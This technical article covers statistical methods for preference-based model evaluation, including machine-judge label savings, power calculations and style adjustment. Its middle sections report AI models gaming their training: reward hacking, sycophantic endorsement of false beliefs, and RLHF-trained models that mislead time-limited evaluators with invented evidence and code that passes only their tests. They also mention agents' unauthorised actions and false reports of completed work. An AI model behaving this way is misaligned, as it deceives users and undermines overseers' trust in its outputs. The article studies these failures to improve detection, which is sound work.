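
| Agreement between machine and rater | Correlation | Human labels saved | Human comparisons needed |
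|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.36 | 13% | 684 |
| 73% | 0.46 | 21% | 619 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 36% | 503 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 64% | 283 |

A weight of 1 improves precision only when agreement exceeds 75%. Below that, the estimate is less precise than using the human labels alone, so the choice of weight matters for most judges.

High agreement between raters and a machine may not reduce the number of human labels needed if one model nearly always wins. Suppose the raters and the machine each choose the trained model in 95% of pairs, but their exceptions are unrelated. They agree on 90.5% of pairs, yet the correlation is zero and the machine labels save no human labels. The story judge's verdicts gave a win rate of 98.3%, so their correlation with the readers' votes could have been at most 0.14, which would save about 2% of the labels. The differences between the judge's ratings might be more useful,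 because they vary even when the verdict does not.

Disagreement among raters also limits how many human labels a machine can save. The best possible machine would predict the share of people who prefer each output, but it could not predict which of those people happened to judge the pair. Its squared correlation with a single human label equals the correlation between two people's labels on the same pair. If the models are evenly matched and raters agree 73% of the time, that correlation is 0.46, so the machine would save only 46% of the human labels. Readers in the story study agreed on overall preference only 51.9% of the time, so the limit there would be about 4%.

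This also suggests how to train a better judge. Li and colleagues trained language models to state the probability that a person would prefer one output over another, instead of just naming a winner. The training reduced the error in these probabilities, although the labels came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a separate dataset with human labels, one of their judges agreed with people 73% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did.

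Machine labels also cannot reduce the uncertainty that comes from having hired these particular raters rather than others. Suppose the 500 human labels in the example came from ten raters, with a correlation of 0.05 between labels by the same person. The standard error would be 4.1 points with the human labels alone, and adding the machine labels would lower it only to 3.9.

### Savings on real comparisons

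In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) tested essentially this method on head-to-head win rates. They used human votes from Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench and calculated the saving separately for each pair of models with at least 100 votes. The table shows the averages.

| Machine | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
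| ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Skywork, a reward model with 8 billion parameters | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork after further training on human votes | 24.8% | 12.6% |

For the last row, Zhou and colleagues trained Skywork only on comparisons that did not involve the model under test. A reward model may have memorised its training comparisons. If the developer also used them for the correction, it would seem to agree with the raters more than it does on new pairs.

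They also checked the theory by repeatedly drawing samples of the votes. The error of the combined estimate fell almost exactly as predicted from r², so a developer can use a small pilot to estimate the saving before committing to the method. Estimates from the machines' verdicts alone had large errors that more verdicts did not remove.

A newer judge does not seem to help much more. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with the human vote on 68.3% of 39,716 untied Arena comparisons. If its verdicts were balanced, that implies a correlation of 0.37 and a saving of about 13% in human labels. The saving could be lower for two closely matched models, because this dataset also includes pairs in which one model is clearly stronger.

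### Judging a model better than the judge

A judge's mistakes matter most when the model under test is better than the judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives an extreme case with two possible answers to each question. Suppose every model under test correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some others. Each extra correct answer disagrees with the judge and counts as a mistake, so the judge ranks the models in reverse order of accuracy.

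Correcting the judge with human labels fixes the ranking, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many human labels this can save. If the judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the model under test succeeds, r² is at most one half. No unbiased method using the same data can then more than double the effective number of human labels.

Suppose a model gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. At best, the judge rejects all 100 bad answers and 100 good ones. Half of its rejections are then wrong, r² is 0.44, and the saving is 44%. As the model and the judge both become more accurate, the maximum saving approaches 50% but never exceeds it.

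The limit is looser for a judge that is better than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, adding its labels could make the human labels worth up to four times as many. This could happen when checking an answer is much easier than writing one.

Dorner and colleagues measured the possible gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest judges assessed a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. The gain was larger when the judge gave a probability instead, and it slightly exceeded two for a model about 5 points less accurate than the judge.

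On MT-Bench, the gain from adding GPT-4's labels was close to a factor of two for some models, far more than the 11.9% saving that Zhou and colleagues found. The difference probably arises because Dorner and colleagues combined each model's comparisons against all its opponents. People and GPT-4 easily agree that a strong model beats a weak one, which raises the correlation between their labels. A developer comparing a trained model with its own baseline does not have this advantage.

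The theorem also seldom applies directly to such a test. If the trained model wins 55% of comparisons, for example, a judge that agrees with raters 68% of the time does not meet the theorem's condition. But halving the number of human labels would still require a judge that agrees with single human labels about 85% of the time, and raters usually disagree with each other too much for that to be possible.

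### Using a hacked reward model

The machine can even be the reward model the developer used for training. Zhou and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert its two scores for a pair into a verdict between 0 and 1. Training may have taught the language model to exploit the reward model's errors, so the verdicts will probably favour the trained model too often. The correction removes this bias relative to the raters because it appears in both M̄′ and M̄.

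A developer could also track the difference between the human and machine ratings during training to see whether reward hacking was getting worse. In the example, the reward model overrates the trained model by 8 points, with a standard error of about 2.

The raters have to judge outputs from the new model, because training can change the reward model's bias. Suppose the reward model had overrated an earlier version by only 2 points. Subtracting those 2 points from the machine's 63% would give 61%, with a narrow interval that misses the raters' true preference. The human-labelled pairs must also be a random sample. If raters judged only the pairs with the closest scores, the difference between human and machine labels on those pairs would not be a fair estimate for the rest.

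Reward hacking usually makes the method less useful, even though the estimate stays unbiased. If raters prefer the trained model 55% of the time but the reward model chooses it in 95% of pairs, using the reward model's verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most about 6%. Using its scores may reduce the number further if the size of the score gap still tracks what raters prefer. With a well-chosen weight and a reasonable number of human labels, a useless reward model does little harm because its weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the raters.

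The correction assumes the raters' choices are correct. If the raters and the reward model both overrate long answers, for example, the difference between them will not reveal this shared bias.

### Ranking many models

*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri et al., 2024) extended the method to rankings. The extension estimates each model's win rate against the others and a joint confidence region for all the rates. If every point in the region puts one model above another, the extension ranks them in that order. Otherwise it leaves their order open, so each model receives a range of possible ranks.

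They tested the method on 12 models with 6,336 Arena comparisons, or 96 for each pair of models. The method used GPT-4's verdicts on all of them and human votes on only 990, or 15 per pair. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times with different samples and compared the results with rankings based on all the human votes. With GPT-4's verdicts alone, the most frequent rank differed from the human ranking for seven of the 12 models, including the top two. With the combined method, it differed for three. The combined method gave wider ranges of possible ranks, but the narrow ranges from GPT-4 alone were often wrong.

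The comparison slightly favours the combined method because its 990 human votes were also part of the full set. Still, the method balanced narrow ranges and agreement with the full human ranking better than the 990 votes alone did. Claude 3 Opus improved on the human votes in the same way, but GPT-3.5 did not.

The guarantee assumes that the choice of comparisons does not depend on earlier results. Collecting more comparisons for models that look close breaks this assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to that case, so a developer can concentrate human labels on the models that are hardest to tell apart and still use machine verdicts.

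## When raters prefer outputs that are not better

A test with enough comparisons, enough raters and fresh prompts can show convincingly that raters prefer a model even when its outputs are no better than the baseline's, or are worse. Preference training makes this more likely because it rewards the language model for exploiting weaknesses that the reward model learned from raters.

### How training enlarges a small bias

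A well-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons, so random label errors have no effect. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns the same preference, because it is trained to predict what raters choose. Training a language model against that reward model then makes agreement more common.

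A slight preference among raters can greatly change a model's behaviour. Suppose that on prompts containing a false belief, the baseline endorses the belief 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. Raters prefer the endorsing answer to the correcting one 56% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.25 under the Bradley–Terry model. If the answers differ in no other way, the ideal solution to the penalised objective multiplies the odds of endorsement by e^(0.25/β). With a penalty β of 0.1, that factor is about 12, and endorsement rises from 20% to 75%.

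Now suppose the developer tests the trained model with new raters who have the same lean. Its win rate on these prompts is

½ + (0.75 − 0.20) × 0.062 ≈ 53.4%

A test with about 1,700 comparisons would detect this preference 80% of the time, even though the trained model repeats false beliefs almost four times as often. Collecting more labels would only make the developer more certain of the preference, and taking majority votes would exaggerate it.

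Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor answers that endorse a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to factual questions, then generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it for each prompt. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers, increasing the number of candidates made endorsement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. Training against these reward models can therefore increase sycophancy on some prompts while reducing it on others, and an average over all prompts may hide the increase.

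### Evaluators with three minutes

The best-known study of this problem in human raters is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

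Both tasks have known answers, so the researchers could measure approval and correctness separately. They sampled 250 questions from each dataset and had evaluators judge the model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. Evaluators saw one output at a time, so the results are approval rates, not win rates. For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one trained on judgements of this task.

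| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Rough p-value for the rise | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 0.04 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 0.18 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 0.001 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The p-values come from a simple calculation that treats the judgements as independent. With 250 judgements of each model and approval near one half, the difference in approval has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25/250), or 4.5 points. A gain of 9.4 points is 2.1 standard errors, so it would just pass an ordinary significance test.

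The result might not pass a more careful test. The team sampled 200 questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and 50 that only one got right, then reweighted the results. If only one model is right on 40% of all questions, those 50 carry 40% of the weight, which raises the standard error to 5.0 points and the p-value to 0.06. Judging both models on the same questions may lower both figures by making the estimated difference more precise.

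The rise in false approvals is better established. It comes from about 100 questions that both models got wrong, and it is about 3.5 standard errors with the general reward model. Wen and colleagues also compared each evaluator's error rate on the two models, which allows for clustering by rater. With the general reward model, the rate rose for 76% of evaluators (p = 0.003). However, each setting had only one trained model, so we can't tell how often the method would have this effect.

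The evaluators' comments suggest how the trained models persuaded them. When answering questions, the original model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence, while the trained model argued consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. On programming tasks, the trained model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests evaluators tried. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The same evaluator had rejected the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of them.

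### Bugs in the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the original study's code and found that it gave the models too little information. During training on question answering, the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough to settle the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so its scores could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones and could reward only arguments that sounded good.

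The critics reran the experiment with the general reward model. With the original code, reward again rose without a gain in accuracy, and the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

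When the critics removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on having full passages. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which means the newer model or the new prompts had stopped the reward hacking even with the text missing. The critics didn't have enough computing time to find out which. This result undercuts their own statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking.

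Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as deliberate. Real raters often lack the time to check a long source, and a reward model without the passage imitates this limitation. Wen's team also said that nobody had prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. The comparison with real raters is a reasonable defence of the weak reward model, but a poor one of the shortened passages, because a rater's lack of time does not stop the language model from reading the full text. If the language model cannot find the right answer, it can improve little except its argument.

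The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary preference training misleads people, or by how much. The critics did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The human results still hold. When training could not reward correctness, evaluators still approved the trained model's answers more often, and they accepted more of its wrong answers. The critics also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products.

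### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one such case, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

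The update did well in standard evaluations and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable results over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

Training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment not based on an experiment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company published no win rates or sample sizes, so outsiders cannot check how strong the A/B results were. A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented the mistake, because chance variation in the results was not the problem.

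Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that people favour agreement most when they judge answers to their own prompts, because they are then likely to share the belief in the prompt. If they are right, hiring separate raters would reduce the problem, but raters who hold the same misconception as the user would still reward answers that agree with it.

### Length, tone and formatting

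Some features that sway raters are easy to count. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), written by the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, measured the effect of length and three kinds of formatting on users' votes. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models were otherwise equal, an answer that was longer by one unit on the normalised scale would win about 56% of the time.

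Tone also affects which answers raters prefer. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to classify the tone of answers on the site. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. When Arena adjusted the ranking for tone, emojis and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell. The Llama result had already caused a dispute, and Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

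Raters may even overlook errors in favour of style. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. *From Lists to Emojis* found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the preference data were enough to give a model a significant formatting bias.

### Adjusted win rates

A length-adjusted win rate estimates how often the trained model would win if both outputs were equally long. The simplest version fits a logistic regression to the comparisons:

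log[ P(trained model wins) / P(baseline wins) ] = a + bL

L is the length of the trained model's output minus the length of the baseline's, b measures how strongly longer outputs tend to win, and a measures the preference for the trained model that length doesn't explain. Setting L to zero, which treats the two outputs as equally long, gives the adjusted win rate, 1/(1 + e^−a).

Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons the trained model's output is one unit longer 800 times and one unit shorter 200 times. It wins 60% of the first group and 45% of the second, or 57% overall. The log odds in the two groups are 0.41 and −0.20. Their midpoint is a = 0.10, so the adjusted win rate is 52.5%.

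The adjustment also reduces precision, raising the standard error from 1.6 to 2.0 points, because it relies heavily on the 200 comparisons in which the trained model wrote less. The raw win rate is more than four standard errors above 50%, but the interval for the adjusted rate runs from about 49% to 56%. The developer would need roughly 60% more labels to estimate the adjusted rate as precisely as the raw one. If the trained model's output were longer by the same amount every time, the developer could not separate a from b with any number of labels.

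In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) applied a fuller version of this adjustment to a benchmark of 805 prompts with a GPT-4 model as judge. Their formula accounts for the difficulty of each prompt and makes the effect of length level off when the difference in length is large. They asked the baseline model to be either concise or detailed and compared the results with its ordinary answers. Its raw win rate was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. After adjustment, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. Many of the models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models that had been through preference training, which fits the suspicion that they had learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer answers.

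LMSYS adds several style features to the Bradley–Terry model in the same way and estimates a coefficient for each along with the models' scores. It divides the difference in length between two answers by their total length, since 20 extra tokens matter more in a 20-token answer than in a 500-token one. In its 2024 ranking, adjusting for style moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

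Adjusting for length does not always change the conclusion. In *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), it moved win rates by at most 6 points and reversed no result. Other evaluators also correct for features unrelated to the text. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added corrections in May 2026 for two biases in a new kind of vote, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as those that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation.

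### When adjustment removes real quality

The main objection to adjusting for style is that style and quality are often related, as with the longer summaries that Stiennon and colleagues' models wrote. An encouraging tone, for example, may be what a discouraged student needs. If training improved the answers by making them more complete, and therefore longer, the regression attributes the gain to length and the adjusted win rate understates the improvement. LMSYS and Arena both acknowledge that their adjustments are observational and cannot rule this out.

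In the example, 57% would be the better measure of quality if the extra length were all useful, and 52.5% if it were all padding. In favour of adjusting for length, Dubois and colleagues report that it raised their benchmark's correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. But Arena's voters also favour long answers, so agreement with them is little evidence of true quality. The increase also had a p-value of 0.07.

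An experiment can answer the question better than a regression. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave model judges two kinds of controlled pairs: an answer with a padded version of itself, and a thorough answer with a truncated one. A judge that simply favors length picks the longer text in both kinds, while one that judges by content rejects the padding and still picks the thorough answer. A developer could show such pairs to human raters. If they chose the padded version only half the time, most of the apparent effect of length would probably come from content, and the developer should not adjust it away.

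Adjustment covers only the features that someone thought to count. It can miss an invented statistic, for example, which need not make an answer longer or more cheerful. Developers can also exploit the adjustment. If a model cut its answers short on prompts it handled badly, the regression would attribute its losses to length and raise its adjusted score. Dubois and colleagues limit how much the length term can explain to discourage this. Reporting both the raw and adjusted win rates at least shows how much of the gain depends on the adjustment.

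### Tests that separate approval from correctness

The most direct check uses tasks with known answers. Let c be the share of a model's outputs that are correct, s the share of correct outputs that raters approve, and f the share of wrong outputs they approve. Then

approval = cs + (1 − c)f

Suppose the baseline is correct 70% of the time, and raters approve 80% of correct outputs (s = 0.80) and 40% of wrong ones (f = 0.40). Its approval rate is 68%. If training raises correctness to 85%, approval rises to 74%. But approval also rises to 74% if correctness stays at 70% and raters come to approve 60% of wrong outputs instead of 40%. A developer who measures only approval cannot tell these two models apart.

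Detecting a rise in f from 40% to 60% with 80% power takes about 94 wrong outputs from each model. That means about 310 outputs per model if 30% are wrong, but nearly 1,900 if only 5% are, so the check needs more outputs when errors are rare, which is also when raters may be least alert to them. The two models' errors should also be similarly hard to spot. If training removes the obvious mistakes, the rest will be harder to spot even if the model has not become more persuasive. Wen and colleagues therefore compared false approvals only on questions that both models got wrong.

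Asking raters to score accuracy separately is cheaper but may not be enough, because raters cannot mark down errors they have not noticed. In *Style Over Substance*, scoring several qualities separately made model judges noticeably better at assessing factual accuracy but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgements.

For the many tasks without an answer key, a developer can give a random subset of the comparisons to experts who have access to sources and no time limit. The experts' verdicts can then correct the ordinary raters' win rate, just as human labels correct a machine's. If raters and experts agree on 70% of pairs and the models are evenly matched, using the raters' labels reduces the number of expert labels needed for a given precision by only about 16%. The developer can also randomly assign raters to short or long time limits. If the trained model's lead shrinks when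 raters have longer to check, some of that lead came from errors they missed under the short limit.

Experts can be fooled as well, and Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check their own models may be too. It helps to test for known weaknesses directly, without relying on raters' preferences. To test for sycophancy, the developer asks each factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken belief added, and counts how often the belief turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The developer gives the baseline the same prompts, so McNemar's test can compare the two models.

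Companies have started to use such measurements alongside preferences. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and would block a release over bad behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. In October 2026, Arena introduced an index that tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports of completed work in real sessions with AI agents. When a language model judges the outputs, its verdicts also need checking against known answers. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following.

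## The size of real gains and a full calculation of the labels needed

The number of labels a test needs depends mostly on the margin, so a developer planning a test needs a realistic estimate of it. Margins in public data range from almost zero to more than 30 points, though nearly all come from comparisons of unrelated models. Most published tests could reliably detect a win rate of 55% to 60%, but could not reliably detect a 53% win rate.

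### Margins in public data

Lee measured the margins of 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 untied votes. The median margin was 0.321 (a win rate of 82%), and detecting it with 90% power takes only about 26 votes. Six of the 34 pairs (17.6%) had a margin of 0.10 or less. The table shows these close pairs alongside those from three other datasets: MT-Bench, Pick-a-Pic (images) and BigCodeArena (code that voters could run).

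| Data | Pairs measured | Share with a margin of 0.10 or less | Median margin of those close pairs | Labels for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 | 17.6% | 0.072 | 506 |
| MT-Bench | 15 | 20.0% | 0.037 | 1,878 |
| Images | 5,016 | 14.2% | 0.045 | about 1,300 |
| Code | 66 | 41% | 0.049 | about 1,100 |

For images and code, the last column comes from applying Lee's formula to the median margins. Lee's paper gives larger numbers, about 1,600 and 1,364, which do not follow from those margins.

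The MT-Bench row is based on only three close pairs and the Arena row on six, so neither reliably shows how common close pairs are. Lee also estimated the margin that a tenth of MT-Bench pairs fall below. The 95% interval for that margin runs from 0.007 to 0.230, so the number of labels needed could be anywhere from about 50 to more than 50,000.

The image and code results have a different weakness, which is that Lee included pairs with as few as ten votes. With ten votes, a model with a true win rate of 70% will win four to six of them about a third of the time, which looks like a close contest. About a third of truly equal pairs with ten votes will fall outside that range. Each prompt in the image data also counts as a separate contest between two models, so the 14.2% for images is not comparable with the 41% for code.

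In Lee's table, MT-Bench has smaller margins than Arena at the 10th percentile, the 25th percentile and the median. Lee nevertheless concludes that MT-Bench's curated prompts produce larger margins than Arena's open-ended ones. The two sets also contain different pairs of models, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the prompts.

For a developer, the main limitation of these margins is that they compare different models, often from different companies, whereas a model and its own baseline have much more in common. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) is a rare public report of human win rates for two versions of one model. Raters compared the model with GPT-4o before and after a final training stage called polishing. Polishing mainly aimed to match human preferences, but it also restored abilities lost when Cohere merged several specialised models into one.

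| Prompts | Win rate against GPT-4o before | After | Implied win rate of the new version over the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 general | 43.2% | 50.4% | 57% |
| 150 reasoning | 41.4% | 51.4% | 60% |
| 300 code | 30.0% | 46.8% | 67% |

The last column uses the Bradley–Terry formula because raters did not compare the two versions directly. If each prompt had one label and the labels were independent, the gains on general and reasoning prompts would be 1.9 and 1.7 standard errors, slightly short of significance, and the gain on code would be 4.3 standard errors. Ties and shared prompts probably make the true standard errors smaller, while shared raters make them larger. A whole stage of training seems to have produced margins of roughly 0.07 to 0.17, and one change to a training recipe would usually produce less.

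### Win rates as Elo gaps

Leaderboards report scores instead of win rates. On the usual Elo scale, a win rate p corresponds to a gap of

400 × log₁₀[p / (1 − p)]

The Bradley–Terry gap is the natural logarithm of the same odds.

| Win rate | Bradley–Terry gap | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 7 |
| 53% | 0.12 | 21 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 35 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 |
| 82% | 1.52 | 263 |

Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point equals about 7 Elo points. The top two models on Arena in November 2026 were 7 points apart, and detecting a gap that small in a direct comparison would take nearly 20,000 untied votes for 80% power.

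Some papers convert win rates to rating points by multiplying the natural-log score by 400, which makes a 55% win rate look like a gap of 80 points instead of 35. Leaderboards that count a tie as half a win also show smaller gaps. If a fifth of votes are ties, a 55% win rate among the rest becomes an average score of 54%, or 28 points.

A leaderboard can produce a stable ranking and still be unable to measure gaps this small. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* used more than 120,000 comparisons from 1,915 raters to rank seven speech systems. About 100 raters were enough to reproduce nearly the same order, but with that many raters the 95% intervals around the scores were still 21 points wide on average. The order settled early because some gaps were large. The leading system was 72 points ahead of the next, equivalent to a 60% win rate.

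### What published evaluations could detect

With n independent, untied comparisons, the smallest margin a test can detect with 80% power is 1.40/√n. Applying this formula to published studies gives a best case, because most had ties, shared raters or both.

Early studies were small. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) collected 275, 200 and 125 human judgements in three comparisons of summarisation models. These comparisons were meant to check whether GPT-4 agreed with people, so they did not need to detect small gains. Two people judged most pairs in the first comparison. If they agreed 73% of the time, the 275 judgements provided as much information as about 194 independent ones. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) used 553 instructions to compare outputs from an older OpenAI model with outputs that a reward model had picked from 64 candidates.

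Recent studies vary more in size but are not consistently larger. *Command A* used about 800 prompts and an average of 65 raters per evaluation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on 150 prompts, with three raters, and called this a "small-scale diagnostic evaluation". *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with a baseline on sets of 50 prompts. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) tested image models in two comparisons of 200 prompts each, all judged by the same three people.

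Two other studies from 2026 collected more labels for different purposes. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, 60 participants cast 600 votes per model and dataset, choosing between a model's imitation of a person and what that person had written. *EIBench*, a test of how models handle emotional conversations, collected 4,416 comparisons from 42 raters but divided them among 15 models, or about 42 comparisons per pair across the 105 possible pairs.

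| Study | Comparisons used in the calculation | Smallest detectable win rate, at best |
|---|---|---|
| *Direct Preference Optimization* | 275, 200 and 125 | 58%, 60% and 63% |
| *Peering Through Preferences* | 553 | 56% |
| *Command A*, all prompts | 800 | 55% |
| *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* | 150 | 61% |
| *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* | 50 per set | 70% |
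| *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* | 200 | 60% |
| *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* | 600 | 56% |
| *EIBench*, one pair of models | 42 | 72% |

In practice, the limits are often worse. On one set of 50 prompts in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, the fine-tuned model won 9 times and the baseline won 5. Assessors judged the other 36 to be ties or failures by both models. With 14 decisive results, the sign test needs at least 12 wins for significance, so the paper reported no significant difference. On another set, the score was 32 to 1, so 50 prompts were more than enough to show a significant difference.

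The image study calculated its intervals by resampling prompts, which leaves out differences between raters. Even if the correlation between one person's labels is only 0.02, labels from three people can carry at most as much information as 3/0.02 = 150 independent labels, which raises the smallest detectable win rate to 61%. Each of the three raters preferred the newly trained models on every group of prompts, so the preference was probably large enough that the omission doesn't matter.

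*EIBench* can do better than the table suggests, because an Elo or Bradley–Terry score also uses each model's results against the other 13. But this improvement depends on a single score per model predicting the results of every contest, which is doubtful for two models that differ only slightly.

Some developers do not publish enough information for this calculation. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports the shares of wins, ties and losses against several competitors, but its evaluation section does not give the number of prompts or raters, so a reader cannot tell whether a small lead is real or due to chance.

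### When to concentrate labels on some prompts

If a developer cannot afford enough labels, collecting them where the models differ most can help when a few prompt types account for most of the difference. By Lee's theorem, it does not help when the difference is spread evenly over prompt types.

Suppose prompts fall into ten equally common types, and the trained model wins 60% of comparisons on two of them and 50% on the rest. Its overall win rate is 52%, which takes 4,906 untied comparisons to detect with 80% power. A total of 197 would be enough if they all came from the two types where the model improved.

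Lee's two-stage method first collects a few labels for every type, then collects the rest for the types with the largest squared margins. The final test uses only the second batch, so the selection does not bias it. Lee recommends the method when the chosen types account for at least 1.5 times their proportional share of the total squared margin, and in the example a fifth of the types account for all of it.

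Those types are hard to find. Lee's rule for the first stage would give each of ten types about 24 labels, and the standard error of a win rate from 24 labels is 10 points, as large as the margin the developer wants to detect. In Lee's simulations, the first stage often picked some wrong types but still helped when the difference was concentrated enough. On real votes, average power rose only from 6.7% to 8.1% across 15 pairs of models on MT-Bench, and the method did not help on Arena.

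A significant result also shows only that raters prefer one of the models on the selected types, which may differ from their preference overall. Because the method selects types by their squared margins, the trained model may be worse on some of them. To estimate the overall win rate, a developer would have to weight each type by its frequency and still collect enough labels on the types that were not selected.

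The evidence also favours spreading comparisons out when ranking many models at once. *UNICBE* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) chose comparisons to cover models and prompts evenly, with extra weight on pairs of models whose win rates were still uncertain. With language models as judges, this method matched the accuracy of random selection with over 17% fewer comparisons.

### Rankings that a few votes can change

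The top spot on a large leaderboard can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to put one version of GPT-4 ahead of another. Changing the leader required removing 18 of 10,501 votes on a leaderboard of web-design models and 92 of 3,355 on MT-Bench.

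Yet the confidence intervals on such leaderboards can be narrow. Suppose one model beats another in 5,010 of 10,000 votes. The 95% interval for its win rate is only two points wide, from 49.1% to 51.1%, but it includes values on both sides of 50%, and removing 20 of the model's wins erases its lead. The interval measures how much the win rate would vary in a new random sample. Whether removing a few votes changes the leader depends on the size of the lead.

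A statistically significant lead can depend on a small share of the votes. If the leader's observed win rate over n votes is δ above 50%, it has 2δn more wins than losses. Removing that many of its wins, a share 2δ of all votes, produces a tie. When the lead is just significant at the 5% level, this share is 1.96/√n, which is 6.2% for 1,000 votes and 0.2% for a million.

Removing votes at random has much less effect, because it removes wins and losses in proportion. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of Arena votes (about 575), the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. The leader never changed on any of the other datasets they tested.

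The two decisive Arena votes were losses by the second-placed model to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In Bradley–Terry scoring, more surprising results affect the score more. A loss to an opponent that a model should beat 90% of the time lowers its score almost twice as much as a loss to an equal. Removing a few upsets can therefore change a score more than removing the same number of ordinary votes.

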